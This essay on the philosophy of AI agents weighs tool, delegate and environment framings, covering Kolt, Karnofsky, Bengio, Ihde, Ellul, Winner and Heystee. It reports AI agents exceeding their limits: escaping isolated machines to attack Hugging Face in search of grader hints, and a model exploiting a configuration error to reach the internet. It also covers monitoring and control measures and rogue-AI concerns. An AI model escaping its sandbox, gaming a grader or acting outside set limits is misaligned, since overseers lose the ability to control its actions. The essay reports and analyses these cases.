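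Economists call a person who delegates a task a *principal* and whoever takes it on an *agent*, and they study the problems that arise between the two. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, which customers to target and how to win them, so the agent has to interpret it, as a human delegate would. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an authoritative summary of American common law, requires human agents to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to go back and ask.

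A good way to distinguish using from delegating is to see what happens when someone tightens control. A firmer grip makes a hammer more useful, but a clerk who approves every letter an agent writes takes back most of the work he wanted to be rid of. As Kolt notes, principals can't fully control their agents without defeating the purpose of having them. Better engineering therefore won't remove the gap in traceability, because the gap comes from the discretion that the customer is paying for.

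Other problems that Kolt takes from economics and law also bear on the three conditions. An agent is likely to know things its principal doesn't, which makes it hard for the principal to judge the work even after it is done. Kolt finds limited though growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but they can still fail their users, for instance by using confidential information for marketing or to train new models. The companies that build agents do so for profit. When an agent uses information in these ways, someone other than the user has set some of its ends, and the user may never find out. AI agents can also pass work on to other agents, as the early agent AutoGPT could, and each handover adds another interpretation between the instruction and the result.

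The comparison with employees fails when it comes to remedies. Kolt doubts that bonuses, monitoring or penalties will work on AI agents as they work on people. An owner can dock a clerk's wages or sack him, and that prospect shapes what the clerk does, but it isn't clear how a fine would affect software. In this respect the agent looks more like a machine, which its owner adjusts or replaces, though it has a delegate's discretion with very few of the usual controls.

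*AI is not a Tool* (Van Biezen, 2025) argues that AI can no longer be seen as a "dumb tool" because people increasingly delegate to machines decisions they once made themselves. The paper is conceptual and presents no data of its own. Even if people do delegate more, this describes their behavior and does not show that AI is more than a tool, since people also delegate decisions to coin tosses.

Classifying agents as instruments can also serve a legal purpose unrelated to the three conditions. The *Restatement* holds that computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt reports that scholars disagree about this, and that some would treat legal agency as a matter of degree that increases with a system's autonomy. He also cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who points out that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its authority.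 If the law treated the invoice software as an agent, the firm could say that nobody had authorised any threats and leave the customer with no one to sue. The firm cannot use this excuse as long as the software is legally an instrument. That seems a good reason for courts to keep the classification, even if it fails philosophically.

### Tool AI as a design choice

People can use AI without delegating action to it, and some of those worried about powerful AI have long proposed building systems that advise and leave the acting to humans. The best-known early version came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In a 2012 passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. His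 example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings, and the software has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

In Karnofsky's scheme, tool and agent AIs both start by calculating, from some data $D$, which action $A$ would do best on some measure $P$. An agent then carries out $A$, while a tool shows a person what $A$ is, what it would probably lead to, and what the alternatives are. *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, illustrates the attraction of tools with an AI that someone has asked to prevent human suffering. It comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the AI only displays its plans, somebody has a chance to see what is wrong with the first.

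On Karnofsky's definition, the final step determines whether a system is a tool, and its builders can set that step either way. The invoice agent becomes a tool if its letters wait in a drafts folder for a person to send. This works for one letter, but the agent can't plan a whole week on Monday because it doesn't yet know what customers will reply, so a person has to approve every round. A tool in this sense need not be neutral, since a system that only displays advice can still slant what it displays or leave the main drawback out of its summary.

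The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that tool AIs would lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If human checking takes up half the time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the process. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, human judgement was a great help until around 2007. After that, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

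Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and when to look something up will learn more and answer better than one that can't. He adds a short proof that an agent can match any tool where action doesn't help and beat it where action does, since the agent can always act as a tool by only communicating. Branwen says this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. That is a large assumption, since the agents that spent days on impossible hacking tasks had evidently not learned this.

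*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose someone asks a planning tool how best to use their resources. The AI is one of those resources, and probably the most capable, so the best plan is likely to involve putting the AI to work, and a person who follows that plan ends up with an agent.

Karnofsky thought the tool should be our default picture of how very general AI would work. Branwen was the better forecaster, at least commercially, since the leading companies now sell agents. Drexler (2019) raised a different objection in *Reframing Superintelligence*, tracing the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent to an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed a comprehensive range of AI services instead, in which one service might find the phone numbers and another draft the letters, with no single system pursuing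 the overall goal.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) revives the tool proposal in a more demanding form. It calls for a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that could help researchers and act as a guardrail on other people's agents. Karnofsky located the difference between tool and agent in the last step, whereas Bengio's group locates it in training. In LawZero's account, training a system to imitate human text and seek approval can produce goal-seeking that no one asked for, which it calls "implicit agency". Such a system could have goals even if it only answered questions, so keeping its output in a drafts folder would not protect against them.

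In LawZero's remedy, training teaches the system to tell "someone claimed X" apart from "X is true", so that it explains what people write without adopting their aims. Training also never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. Separate code, which people can audit, carries out any searches or other actions. LawZero reports a mathematical argument that, if certain assumptions hold, this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. How reassuring this is depends on how closely real training matches those assumptions. Consequence invariance removes the system's incentive to influence events, but its answers can still affect them. A forecast that a firm will go bust can help to ruin it, much as Google Maps changes the traffic because thousands of drivers follow its suggestions.

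A Scientist AI would probably come closer to a pure instrument than any AI now on sale. It would still not be entirely neutral between ends, because LawZero's design includes a guardrail that withholds answers it rates as too risky. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, far less than the funding behind commercial agents. For now, a Scientist AI's realistic role may be as a guardrail that monitors agents others have already decided to build.

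A less ambitious approach is to accept agents but limit how much they decide. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade systems by who controls what. The invoice examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Level | What the model settles | With the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It drafts a reminder, which ordinary code prints |
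| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | It sorts replies into promises and disputes |
| Call to a software tool | Which software tool runs, and with what details | It picks email or telephone and fills in the address |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to carry on | It chases a customer again, or gives up |
| Fully autonomous agent | What the program itself contains | It writes and runs new code to track down a debtor |

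Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control users give up, the greater the risks to people. They would not go as far as the bottom row, where systems write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and they think systems with partial human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. The grading fits the three conditions quite well. A simple processor is an instrument on almost any view, and traceability weakens with each row below it.

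The bottom two rows are hard to separate because coding agents now routinely write and run their own code, which leaves only the phrase about predefined constraints to distinguish the rows. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. Those agents had constraints, in the form of written instructions and machines that were supposed to be isolated, so they nominally belonged in the higher of the two rows until they found a way out of those machines.

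## AI agents as an environment

The customer who received the legal threat never used the invoice agent and may not know it exists, so she learns very little by asking whether it served its user's ends. Late payment now brings her letters faster than any clerk could write them, and if she asks for two more weeks, her request goes to software. If most firms run such agents, she can't avoid them by taking her business elsewhere. For her, they are part of the conditions of doing business, as the banking system is.

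### What makes a technology an environment

A technology is an environment if it is pervasive, if it addresses no one in particular, and if it works by changing people's options.

A pervasive technology affects people who never chose it. Someone who dislikes electric light and goes to bed at sunset still lives in a town that holds its meetings at eight in the evening.

AI agents can meet the condition of addressing no one even though each message they send, such as an invoice reminder, has an addressee, because the general presence of such agents has none. The postal service is similar. It carries letters to named people, but as a whole it addresses nobody, and it changed how far apart families could live and how firms did business regardless of what any one letter said.

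An environment also influences people without orders or persuasion, by making some things easier, harder or invisible. *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation* (Wellner, 2024) describes an experiment in which Ali and colleagues (2019) placed job advertisements on Facebook, all aimed at the same audience. Facebook's system delivered the lumber job ads to an audience that was over 90% men and the janitor job ads to one that was over 65% women. Nobody rejected the women who weren't shown the lumber jobs, but they had no way of noticing that the vacancies were missing from what they saw.

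AI agents can clearly change people's options, and in large numbers they address no one. It is less clear whether they are pervasive yet. Mykhailov (2025), in *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, writes that AI now enters every domain of life, but this claim covers translation, search and newsfeeds as well as agents. Agents probably already form an environment for people at firms that run thousands of them.

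### The other sense of "environment"

AI researchers use "environment" to mean an agent's task environment, which for the invoice agent includes the accounts program, the mail server, the customers and the clerk. People are part of that environment, whereas philosophers use the word for something people live in. "Agents adapt to their environment" and "agents are becoming our environment" could both be true of the same office, and neither claim supports the other.

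A task environment also depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that judging whether a system has agency requires first choosing a *reference frame*. The frame sets the system's boundary and determines what counts as causing its actions, pursuing a goal and adapting. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

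The invoice agent's record of earlier days, which the harness feeds to the model, is similar to the stick. If the boundary includes only the model, the record is part of the task environment and the agent remembers nothing, but if it also includes the harness, the agent has a memory. The same question applies on a larger scale to the agents that exchanged messages before the Hugging Face attack. If each agent has its own boundary, the other 1,200 or so were part of its task environment, whereas a boundary around the whole group makes them a single system with many parts.

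Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and extend the point to goals. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of doing so under some frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave the formal definition of a frame to later work. "Arbitrary" seems too strong if it means every frame is equally good, and they themselves suggest one could pick frames by how well they predict or explain.

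The philosophers' sense of "environment" depends much less on where one draws the line around an agent. A customer gets the same letters from an invoice agent wherever one draws the line. This sense also doesn't require an agent, since a street plan shapes a town without sensing or doing anything.

### Ihde's four relations

The American philosopher Don Ihde founded *postphenomenology*, a school that studies how technologies come between people and the world and shape what people notice and do. In 1979 he distinguished four relations between people and technology, which differ mainly in where a person's attention goes. Two of them are called "hermeneutic", meaning that the person has to interpret something, and "alterity", meaning otherness.

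| Relation | Where attention goes | Older example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Through the technology, to the world | A pair of glasses | A model tidies the clerk's sentences as he types, and he thinks only about the customer |
| Hermeneutic | To a reading or text that represents the world | A thermometer | He reads an agent's summary of who has paid instead of the bank statement |
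| Alterity | To the technology itself | A cash machine | He argues with a chatbot about whether to chase an elderly customer |
| Background | Elsewhere, while the technology runs | Air conditioning | The agent sends reminders for weeks, and he notices it only when it stops |

Of these, only the background relation describes surroundings. Aydin, González Woge and Verbeek (2018), in *Technological Environmentality*, quote Ihde's description of background technology as an "absent presence". For example, people in a room don't attend to the heating, but it is part of what it's like to be there. Ihde thought that background technologies might affect experience more subtly and indirectly because people don't attend to them.

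The clerk could have all four relations with the same AI system in one afternoon. An AI system can also be an environment for one person and something else for another, just as a car is one thing to its driver and another to the city.

### Machines as quasi-others

Ihde called a machine in the alterity relation a *quasi-other*, meaning something that a person meets as if it were somebody. A cash machine that prompts for a number and waits for a reply already counted, so the theory could accommodate chatbots decades before they worked well. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025) report in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, drawing on earlier work on chatbots, that Ihde placed the quasi-other in the person's perception. The machine need not perceive anything in return. A customer who thanks the invoice agent for its patience is in an alterity relation with it, whether or not the agent has any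 patience.

Mykhailov thinks that AI challenges the concept, and asks whether AI systems are quasi-others in a more radical sense than earlier machines. He leaves the question open in his editorial. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann offer part of an answer. With GPT-2 and GPT-3, people typed the beginning of a text and the program continued it. In 2022 ChatGPT replaced this with a chat window, where people could use habits from messaging each other, such as greetings, polite questions and thanks. Older assistants like Siri needed specific commands and often failed in ways that spoiled the impression of talking to someone. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann consider conversation with ChatGPT a new quality of alterity relation, but hold that users know quite well that no human being is there. On that account, ChatGPT is a far more convincing quasi-other than a cash machine, but not an "other" in any stronger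 sense.

A different criticism is that Ihde traces otherness mainly to the person perceiving it, which fits poorly with the postphenomenological view that people and technologies shape each other. His account also makes moral questions harder to ask. If the customer simply perceives the invoice agent as a sympathetic person, the company that gave it a warm voice seems to have had no part in that perception.

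That criticism is fair, but repairing the concept of alterity wouldn't make it a test of whether something is an actor, because alterity concerns how a technology appears to someone. An agent that works through a firm's accounts overnight appears to nobody, yet it may do more in those hours than it ever does in conversation. A talking doll has no goals, but it is a quasi-other to a child.

### Reversing the arrow

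Phenomenologists use *intentionality* to mean that experience is directed at something, as seeing is always seeing a tree or a face. It doesn't mean having intentions in the everyday sense. Ihde and his followers write each relation as a short formula with an arrow pointing from the "I" towards the world. For AI, Wellner proposes reversing the arrow so that it points at the person. She also replaces "technology" with "algorithm" and "world" with "dataset", arguing that an AI system has access to the world only as its data depict it.

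Her version of the hermeneutic relation, for example, is

I ← (algorithm – dataset)

A social media newsfeed fits this formula. The person reads it to find out what is going on, but an algorithm has already selected what that person will see, and nobody outside the company knows quite how. In place of embodiment she has systems that read the body, such as a face recognition gate that decides whether a traveller may pass. Her counterpart to alterity includes the autocomplete in WhatsApp, which often suggested to women writing in Hebrew that they change a feminine form to a masculine one. For the background relation she writes

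(I ←) algorithm → dataset

The brackets mark whatever has withdrawn from attention. In Ihde's version that was the technology, while here it is the person, whom Wellner calls the least important element in the transaction. Systems that analyse people's browsing histories are an example. She also coins the word *relegation* for delegation imposed on a user who can't refuse it. Customers who must deal with a firm's invoice agent are in much the same position, although they aren't its users.

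The reversed arrow describes newsfeeds and border gates well, but it doesn't single out AI agents, since a speed camera is also directed at people and acts on them by sending a fine. Replacing "world" with "dataset" is also a poor fit for an agent that reads replies from real customers and answers them the same morning. Wellner's claim that AI has an intense intentionality of its own can mislead readers who take "intentionality" in its everyday sense, because a system can be directed at people, by detecting and sorting them, without trying to achieve anything.

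Aydin and colleagues separate background relations from *immersion* relations, in which the surroundings, unlike a street plan, detect people and act on them. One of their examples is a care home that lets residents with Alzheimer's disease move freely inside but keeps them from wandering off. The residents wear clothes with chips in them, and the building opens some doors and not others according to the chip.

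The door treats one resident differently from another, which strains the condition that an environment addresses no one. It doesn't quite break the condition, because the building applies the same rule to anyone with the same kind of chip. The rule isn't aimed at any particular resident, even though it affects each one individually. If the rule is what matters, a smart building is still an environment, only a more responsive one.

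### Ten thousand reasonable requests

Ihde's relations begin with one person and one piece of technology. Aydin and colleagues see this as a limitation, and Blok (2024), in *Ecological Hermeneutic Phenomenology*, objects that this narrow focus is no longer enough for technologies like AI because it neglects people's political and economic involvement. AI agents add a more mechanical reason to look beyond one person and one agent, since large numbers of agents can produce effects that none produces alone.

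In an invented example, a public register lets anyone look up a company's current address and can answer 2,000 requests a minute. Ten thousand firms each have an invoice agent that starts work at nine on Monday and needs one address, so the register receives 10,000 requests at once.

If the agents waited, the last would have its answer by five past nine. But suppose each agent gives up on a request after a minute without a reply and sends it again, which is sensible when a message may have got lost. The register answers 2,000 requests in the first minute. The other 8,000 agents then resend theirs, and the queue grows to 16,000, of which the oldest 8,000 are useless because no agent is still waiting for them. The register has no way to separate these from the current requests, so it spends the next four minutes answering them. By then the agents have given up on their second attempts too.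 The queue grows by 6,000 a minute, and after 9:01 no agent gets an answer that it is still waiting for.

No agent was trying to cause the collapse. Each was requesting one address, and a person watching any one of them would have seen nothing wrong. Removing one agent or giving it a different goal would have made no difference, since 9,999 requests would have caused the same collapse. The collapse depended on the number of agents, their common starting time, their habit of retrying after a minute and the capacity of the register. Ten thousand simple scripts with the same timer would have done the same damage.

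AI agents meet all three conditions for an environment when they bring down a register that other people use. A shopkeeper who has no agent then can't check a supplier's address before posting a parcel. The agents affect him although he never chose them, none of them addresses him, and he loses an option he had before. They might even be a worse environment than the same number of human clerks, because clerks work at different times and try different things, while agents that run on the same model are likely to choose the same register and wait the same time before trying again.

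Ten thousand agents is not a large number by current standards. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's main internal platform was running about 30,000 agents at a time on research and engineering tasks. That is about three times as many as in the example, on one platform at one company. Anthropic knows how many agents the platform is running, whereas the 10,000 firms in the example don't know what the others are running.

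Anthropic also screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it made more than a billion such decisions and blocked roughly 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A check on single actions, however good, would have let through every request to the register. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes another system that reviews the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but a later review would still have come too late for the register, which was lost within a minute.

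### Choosing a target

The environment category leaves out the agents' goals, so it works well for the register but badly when those goals are what matters.

As a test, suppose that the care home's managers replace the door rule with an AI agent and tell it to keep a resident called Mr Jansen indoors. Under the old rule, he could perhaps hang up the cardigan with the chip in it and walk out behind a visitor without the building responding. The agent might notice that the chip hasn't moved for an hour, search the camera footage, call the night nurse, or tell him over a loudspeaker that his daughter is on her way. It targets one man and looks for another method when one fails. A resident who learned how the old doors worked could plan around them, but with the agent he would have to anticipate what it would try next.

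AI agents get round obstacles differently from natural surroundings. A river flows round a rock, but water only ever moves to the lowest point next to it, so a river that runs into a closed basin stays there as a lake. OpenAI's agents did things that took them further from a finished task for a while, such as leaving a note for other agents and waiting for replies. Weeds are a closer comparison, since they become resistant to weedkiller and so get past an obstacle that someone put there on purpose. But this happens over many generations, as the plants that aren't resistant die. No single plant tries a second approach, whereas the invoice agent may be phoning the customer by 9:02 if it gets no answer from the register.

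This doesn't remove agents from the environment category. A forest full of wolves is part of a nearby village's surroundings, and the wolves affect where the children play and when the shepherds come home. But if one wolf has spent three nights testing the fence around one flock, "the forest is dangerous" poorly describes the shepherd's problem.

Hugging Face was in the shepherd's position in July 2026. The agents went there for solutions or hints about the grader, and would have been less likely to target a company that had neither. When Hugging Face closed a security hole, it had to consider where the agents would look next. The register's owners could fix their problem by buying more capacity, because nothing was targeting them or trying to bring the service down.

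## Technology that develops beyond anyone's direction

Every firm whose agent helped swamp the register had made a sensible purchase, partly because its rivals had agents too. Nobody had decided that a whole economy should use software to chase its debts. Jacques Ellul believed that most modern technology spreads this way. With his idea of autonomous technique, he tried to explain how a development can have no director even though someone chose every step deliberately.

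### Ellul's six characteristics

A technique is any consistent method of getting a result, even striking a flint to make a spark. Modern technique is much larger. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, quotes Ellul's definition of it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. It includes machines, but also filing systems, advertising and athletes' training plans.

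In Ellul's account, techniques had a minor place in older societies. People had few ways of doing any one thing, seldom tried to improve them and rarely learned their neighbours' methods, so a technique had to fit in with how they already lived. That changed around 1800, which Ellul attributes to a coincidence of several conditions, including a growing population and a favourable economy. He identifies six characteristics of technique since then.

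*Automatism* means that once people judge methods only by efficiency, measurement determines which one they use, and the choice is no more personal than deciding whether 4 is bigger than 3. If an invoice agent collects the same debts as two clerks at a tenth of the cost, a manager has to justify keeping the clerks but not replacing them.

*Self-augmentation* means that each advance creates problems and opportunities that lead to further advances, so technique grows without anyone planning it. One of Ellul's examples is the internal combustion engine, which made both the car and the submarine possible. He also thought that exceptional people no longer mattered much, because anyone with the right training could make the next discovery. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) finds some support for this in the work of the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber,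 who collected cases of people independently inventing the same thing at about the same time. If Bell had not produced the telephone in 1876, Gray or somebody else would have done so within a year or two.

*Monism* is the claim that techniques form a single whole, so nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad. Ellul's example is that atomic research had to produce the bomb before it could produce power stations. But physicists in Chicago ran a reactor in 1942, more than two years before the first bomb, and Canada has generated nuclear power for decades without building a bomb. Ellul could reply that Canada drew on wartime research. That is true, but it shows that the bomb and the power station are closely related, not that nobody could have had one without the other.

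The *linking together of techniques* means that techniques came to depend on one another. More productive machines required new ways of selling, workers and buyers had to live in cities, and the cities then required planners and mass entertainment to make them bearable. *Universalism* means that technique spreads to every place and every part of life. For example, a port requires much the same cranes to unload a container ship in Brazil as in Korea, whatever the other differences between the two countries.

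The sixth characteristic, *autonomy*, sums up the others. Ellul holds that politics and economics respond to technique more than they steer it, and that technique is not subject to any outside morality, so technical standards alone determine whether something ought to be done. Winner quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 testimony about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 the design was poor, and Oppenheimer thought one could argue against wanting the bomb even if it could be built. By 1951 the ethics of the weapon had not changed, but the design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that."

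Ellul often writes as if technique wanted things. Heystee warns against taking this literally, because technique exists only when people or machines carry it out, and he tries to restate Ellul's claims in terms of people performing technical operations. This is an improvement, but it also makes the question of how technique can be autonomous harder to avoid, since people can sometimes refuse to perform those operations.

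### Winner on people and their ends

Winner's own contribution is the concept of *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. For instance, after NASA had put people on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, flights to Mars and colonies among the asteroids. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the organisation should not break up. He found the same pattern in American schools, where pupils spent much of their final year practising whatever a machine-marked test could record. Since the test didn't measure writing, an official of the testing organisation worried that teachers would stop asking pupils to write.

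The same could happen at the invoice firm. The agent's accounts record payments but not goodwill. After a year the managers might discuss only the share of invoices paid on time, and the elderly customer who always used to get another fortnight would just lower that figure. The firm set out to get its money while keeping its customers, but it would now be pursuing only the part of that aim the software could count, without anyone having chosen to be less lenient.

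Winner thinks people still direct technology, but their relation to it isn't the one that ordinary talk of tools leads us to expect. He also thinks Ellul's account of how technology develops mistakenly treats science and technique as the same thing, describes discovery as a steady accumulation when it often involves conflict and changes of direction, and ignores the difference between inventing something in a laboratory and putting it to use outside.

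The most serious problem concerns human agency. Winner criticises theorists who describe technology as evolving like a species, because they start with categories that leave people out and then conclude that people have disappeared. He asks whether Ellul does the same. Ellul's defence is that he is describing society as a whole, where individual choices cancel out or make no difference, and that he never denied that individuals choose. Winner partly accepts this, since scientists have reported feeling that individual choices make little difference. The physicist Werner Heisenberg thought that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Fermi or Joliot would have done so a few years later.

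But Winner later came to criticise Ellul for ignoring human agency, as Wha-Chul Son explains in the encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology*. In Winner's view, technology is at most "semiautonomous", and people let it get out of control by overlooking its political side. The two therefore propose different remedies. Ellul recommends an "ethics of non-power", in which people decide not to do everything that technology lets them do, while Winner wants technologies flexible enough for the public to have a say in them.

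Historians also object that technologies don't follow an inner logic of efficiency. Son's entry gives the example of a bicycle with a large front wheel, which lost out to a rival design because people began to see bicycles as transport and no longer mainly as sport. *Technique and Control*, a book on Ellul's sociology, adds that he plays down the role of governments and firms in driving innovation, although the American military paid for one of the first electronic computers to help aim artillery.

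Son replies to the bicycle example that Ellul's theory concerns the whole system, so the history of one device is irrelevant. But if neither a bicycle nor a cancelled project can count against the theory, it is difficult to say what could. American politicians ended federal funding for a supersonic airliner in 1971, after years of work and while the manufacturers still wanted to build it. A defender of Ellul's theory can say that the aircraft was too expensive to be efficient, but the same reply is available for almost any refusal of a technology.

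### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Ellul used autonomy to describe how technology develops, while an AI agent's autonomy describes how a running system operates. Losing control of technological development is therefore different from losing control of an agent.

| | A technical order whose next step no one decides | A device that acts without direction |
|---|---|---|
| What is autonomous | The course of development across a society | One running system, or a group of them |
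| What loss of control means | People can't refuse or redirect a more efficient method, even when they would prefer to | The system does things its operators don't want, and they can't stop or correct it |
| With the invoices | A firm that would rather keep its clerks buys an agent, because its rivals' costs have fallen | The agent goes on sending threats after the clerk has told it to stop |
| What would restore control | Laws, agreements between competitors, public influence over design, or a shared willingness to do without | Withdrawing its access, switching it off, retraining it, or requiring approval before it acts |

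Winner noticed in 1977 that fiction deliberately mixes the two meanings. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", humanity lives underground and a vast Machine provides everything. One character complains that people built it to do their will and can no longer make it do so. Forster's machine symbolizes a whole society's dependence, and Winner thinks the life that readers sense in it is human life that people have put into their own creations. Some AI agents do run for days without direction, so a sentence such as "we can't control it any more" could now describe either a society's dependence on its technology or the software itself.

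The two kinds of control can also work against each other. Better locks and monitoring make agents safer to run, so companies run more of them, and any one firm finds it harder to do without them. Someone who cares only about controlling devices will see this as success, but Ellul would not have. In *The Technological Society* (1964), he discusses the "thinking machines" that technicians hoped would help people master their new surroundings, and calls them techniques of the second degree and nothing more. He thought the technicians were following an old principle, "A technical problem demands a technical solution."

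### Heystee's case against worrying about rogue AI

Heystee uses Ellul to criticise people who warn that AI might one day escape human control. His main examples are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Something is out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back under them.
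2. Modern society pursues efficiency, and human ends carry weight only where they agree with it.
3. There is no obvious way to change this, since technique is not a machine that anyone could switch off, and most people contribute to it willingly.
4. So technological society is already out of control.
5. Those who warn about rogue AI put the loss of control in the future, and so overlook the one that has already happened.

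Heystee keeps to one of the two meanings of "autonomous" up to the fourth step of his argument. His definition of "out of control" is broad enough to cover a society as well as a machine. He refuses to call technique "rogue" because a rogue AI would oppose people and frustrate them, whereas technique absorbs their wishes. He also criticizes Bostrom for looking for a particular machine to confine.

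The problem is the fifth step. Heystee says that these writers' basic concerns are "already realized in the present", and that Ellul would probably say that the future they warn of is our present. But Bostrom is concerned about a system that outwits people and perhaps kills them all. A society that cares too much about efficiency isn't an early instance of this, however bad it may be. Both can be described as a loss of control, but Heystee needs them to be the same danger. His argument would work if he claimed only that there are two losses of control and that one of them gets too little attention. He comes close to saying this at the end, where he grants that a rogue superintelligence might well threaten humanity's existence and leaves its likelihood to the experts.

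It is also doubtful that those Heystee criticises assume people are comfortably in charge of AI development. He reports that the Center for AI Safety itself expects the drive for efficiency to shape that development, even at the expense of safety.

The second step is also weaker than it looks. A society can pursue efficiency and still serve its members' interests much of the time, as when a cheaper way of making a vaccine protects more children. Heystee's definition requires technique to act *against* human purposes, yet he also says that technique shapes those purposes until people are content with the result. Claiming that a society works against the interests of people who are content with it requires an account of their interests that doesn't depend on what they want. Ellul's Christianity gave him such an account, but Heystee doesn't supply one.

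Heystee's strongest point is that proposals to control AI tend to assume that somebody is able to carry them out. An off switch is not much use if the company that holds it expects to go bankrupt by pressing it. Heystee predicted in 2023 that the social forces behind AI would keep it developing despite calls for a pause, and that people's ability to limit or direct technical development would be "marginal at best". He also wrote that no particular machine had yet defied people significantly, but the attack on Hugging Face has since made that claim out of date. His prediction about pauses is harder to judge.

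### When AI does the research

In Ellul's account, technique still needs people to grow. According to Winner, self-augmentation requires people who want new techniques and are ready to adopt them, organised groups working in every technical field, and existing techniques to combine. The word "self" was close to a figure of speech, since humans did the research. If AI systems designed their own successors, the word would be much closer to literally true.

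In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its AI model, Claude, "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. These figures need some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and Claude still worked under human supervision. Claude can lead a piece of work in this sense even if a person asked for it and can stop it.

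Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of development. This may seem to conflict with the 26%, but a little arithmetic suggests that it doesn't. Suppose that Claude's share of the work took no time at all and that the rest took as long as before. If the share is $s$, the whole would go faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

which is about 1.35 when $s$ is 0.26. Doubling the pace in this way would need a share of one half, even with an infinitely fast Claude. The calculation is crude. It treats the 26% as a share of working time, which it may not be, and it ignores whatever help Claude gives on the other 74%. It also leaves out waiting for computer time, which no amount of quick thinking removes. Still, it shows why a large share of the work can go together with a modest change in speed, and why the speed could change more sharply later. Going from 26% to 50% would add more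 than going from nothing to 26%, and going from 50% to 75% would add more again.

At Anthropic, at least, the software contributes to the next version of itself, but people still do or direct most of the work, and the feedback has not yet produced the runaway growth that "self-augmentation" suggests.

Ellul's claim was about who decides, so speed may be the wrong thing to watch. He and Winner would probably react to the 26% in opposite ways. Ellul thought technicians were interchangeable and that a machine could do the work of a person who merely picks the most efficient option. For him, replacing researchers with Claude would confirm what was already the case. Winner would see a real loss, because researchers are among the few people in a position to object. In 1974 an international group of molecular biologists halted part of their own work on DNA because they feared it might endanger human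 life. An AI system leading such work might raise the same objection, but only if its developer had trained it to and somebody was reading what it wrote.

### The pauses of 2026

The biologists' moratorium lasted until 1975, when they concluded that existing safeguards were adequate. Winner called it the first in memory and wrote that any suggestion of slowing scientific research was "unthinkable at present".

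OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits people had set for it.

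These decisions count against the strongest version of Ellul's view. If automatism held without exception, a company that could train a more capable model would train and sell it, and nobody could decide otherwise. People at OpenAI and Anthropic did decide otherwise, several times in about two months, while competing with each other. Heystee's remark that nobody listens to calls for a pause looks too sweeping.

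An Ellulian could reasonably reply, however, that an agent that escapes its test environment is defective, like a car with bad brakes, and that halting production to repair a defect serves efficiency. The September pause ended after such repairs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carried a Reuters report of 23 October, training restarted on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident, after OpenAI had tightened security and blocked internet access. As with the biologists, the work resumed once the people doing it were satisfied with the safeguards.

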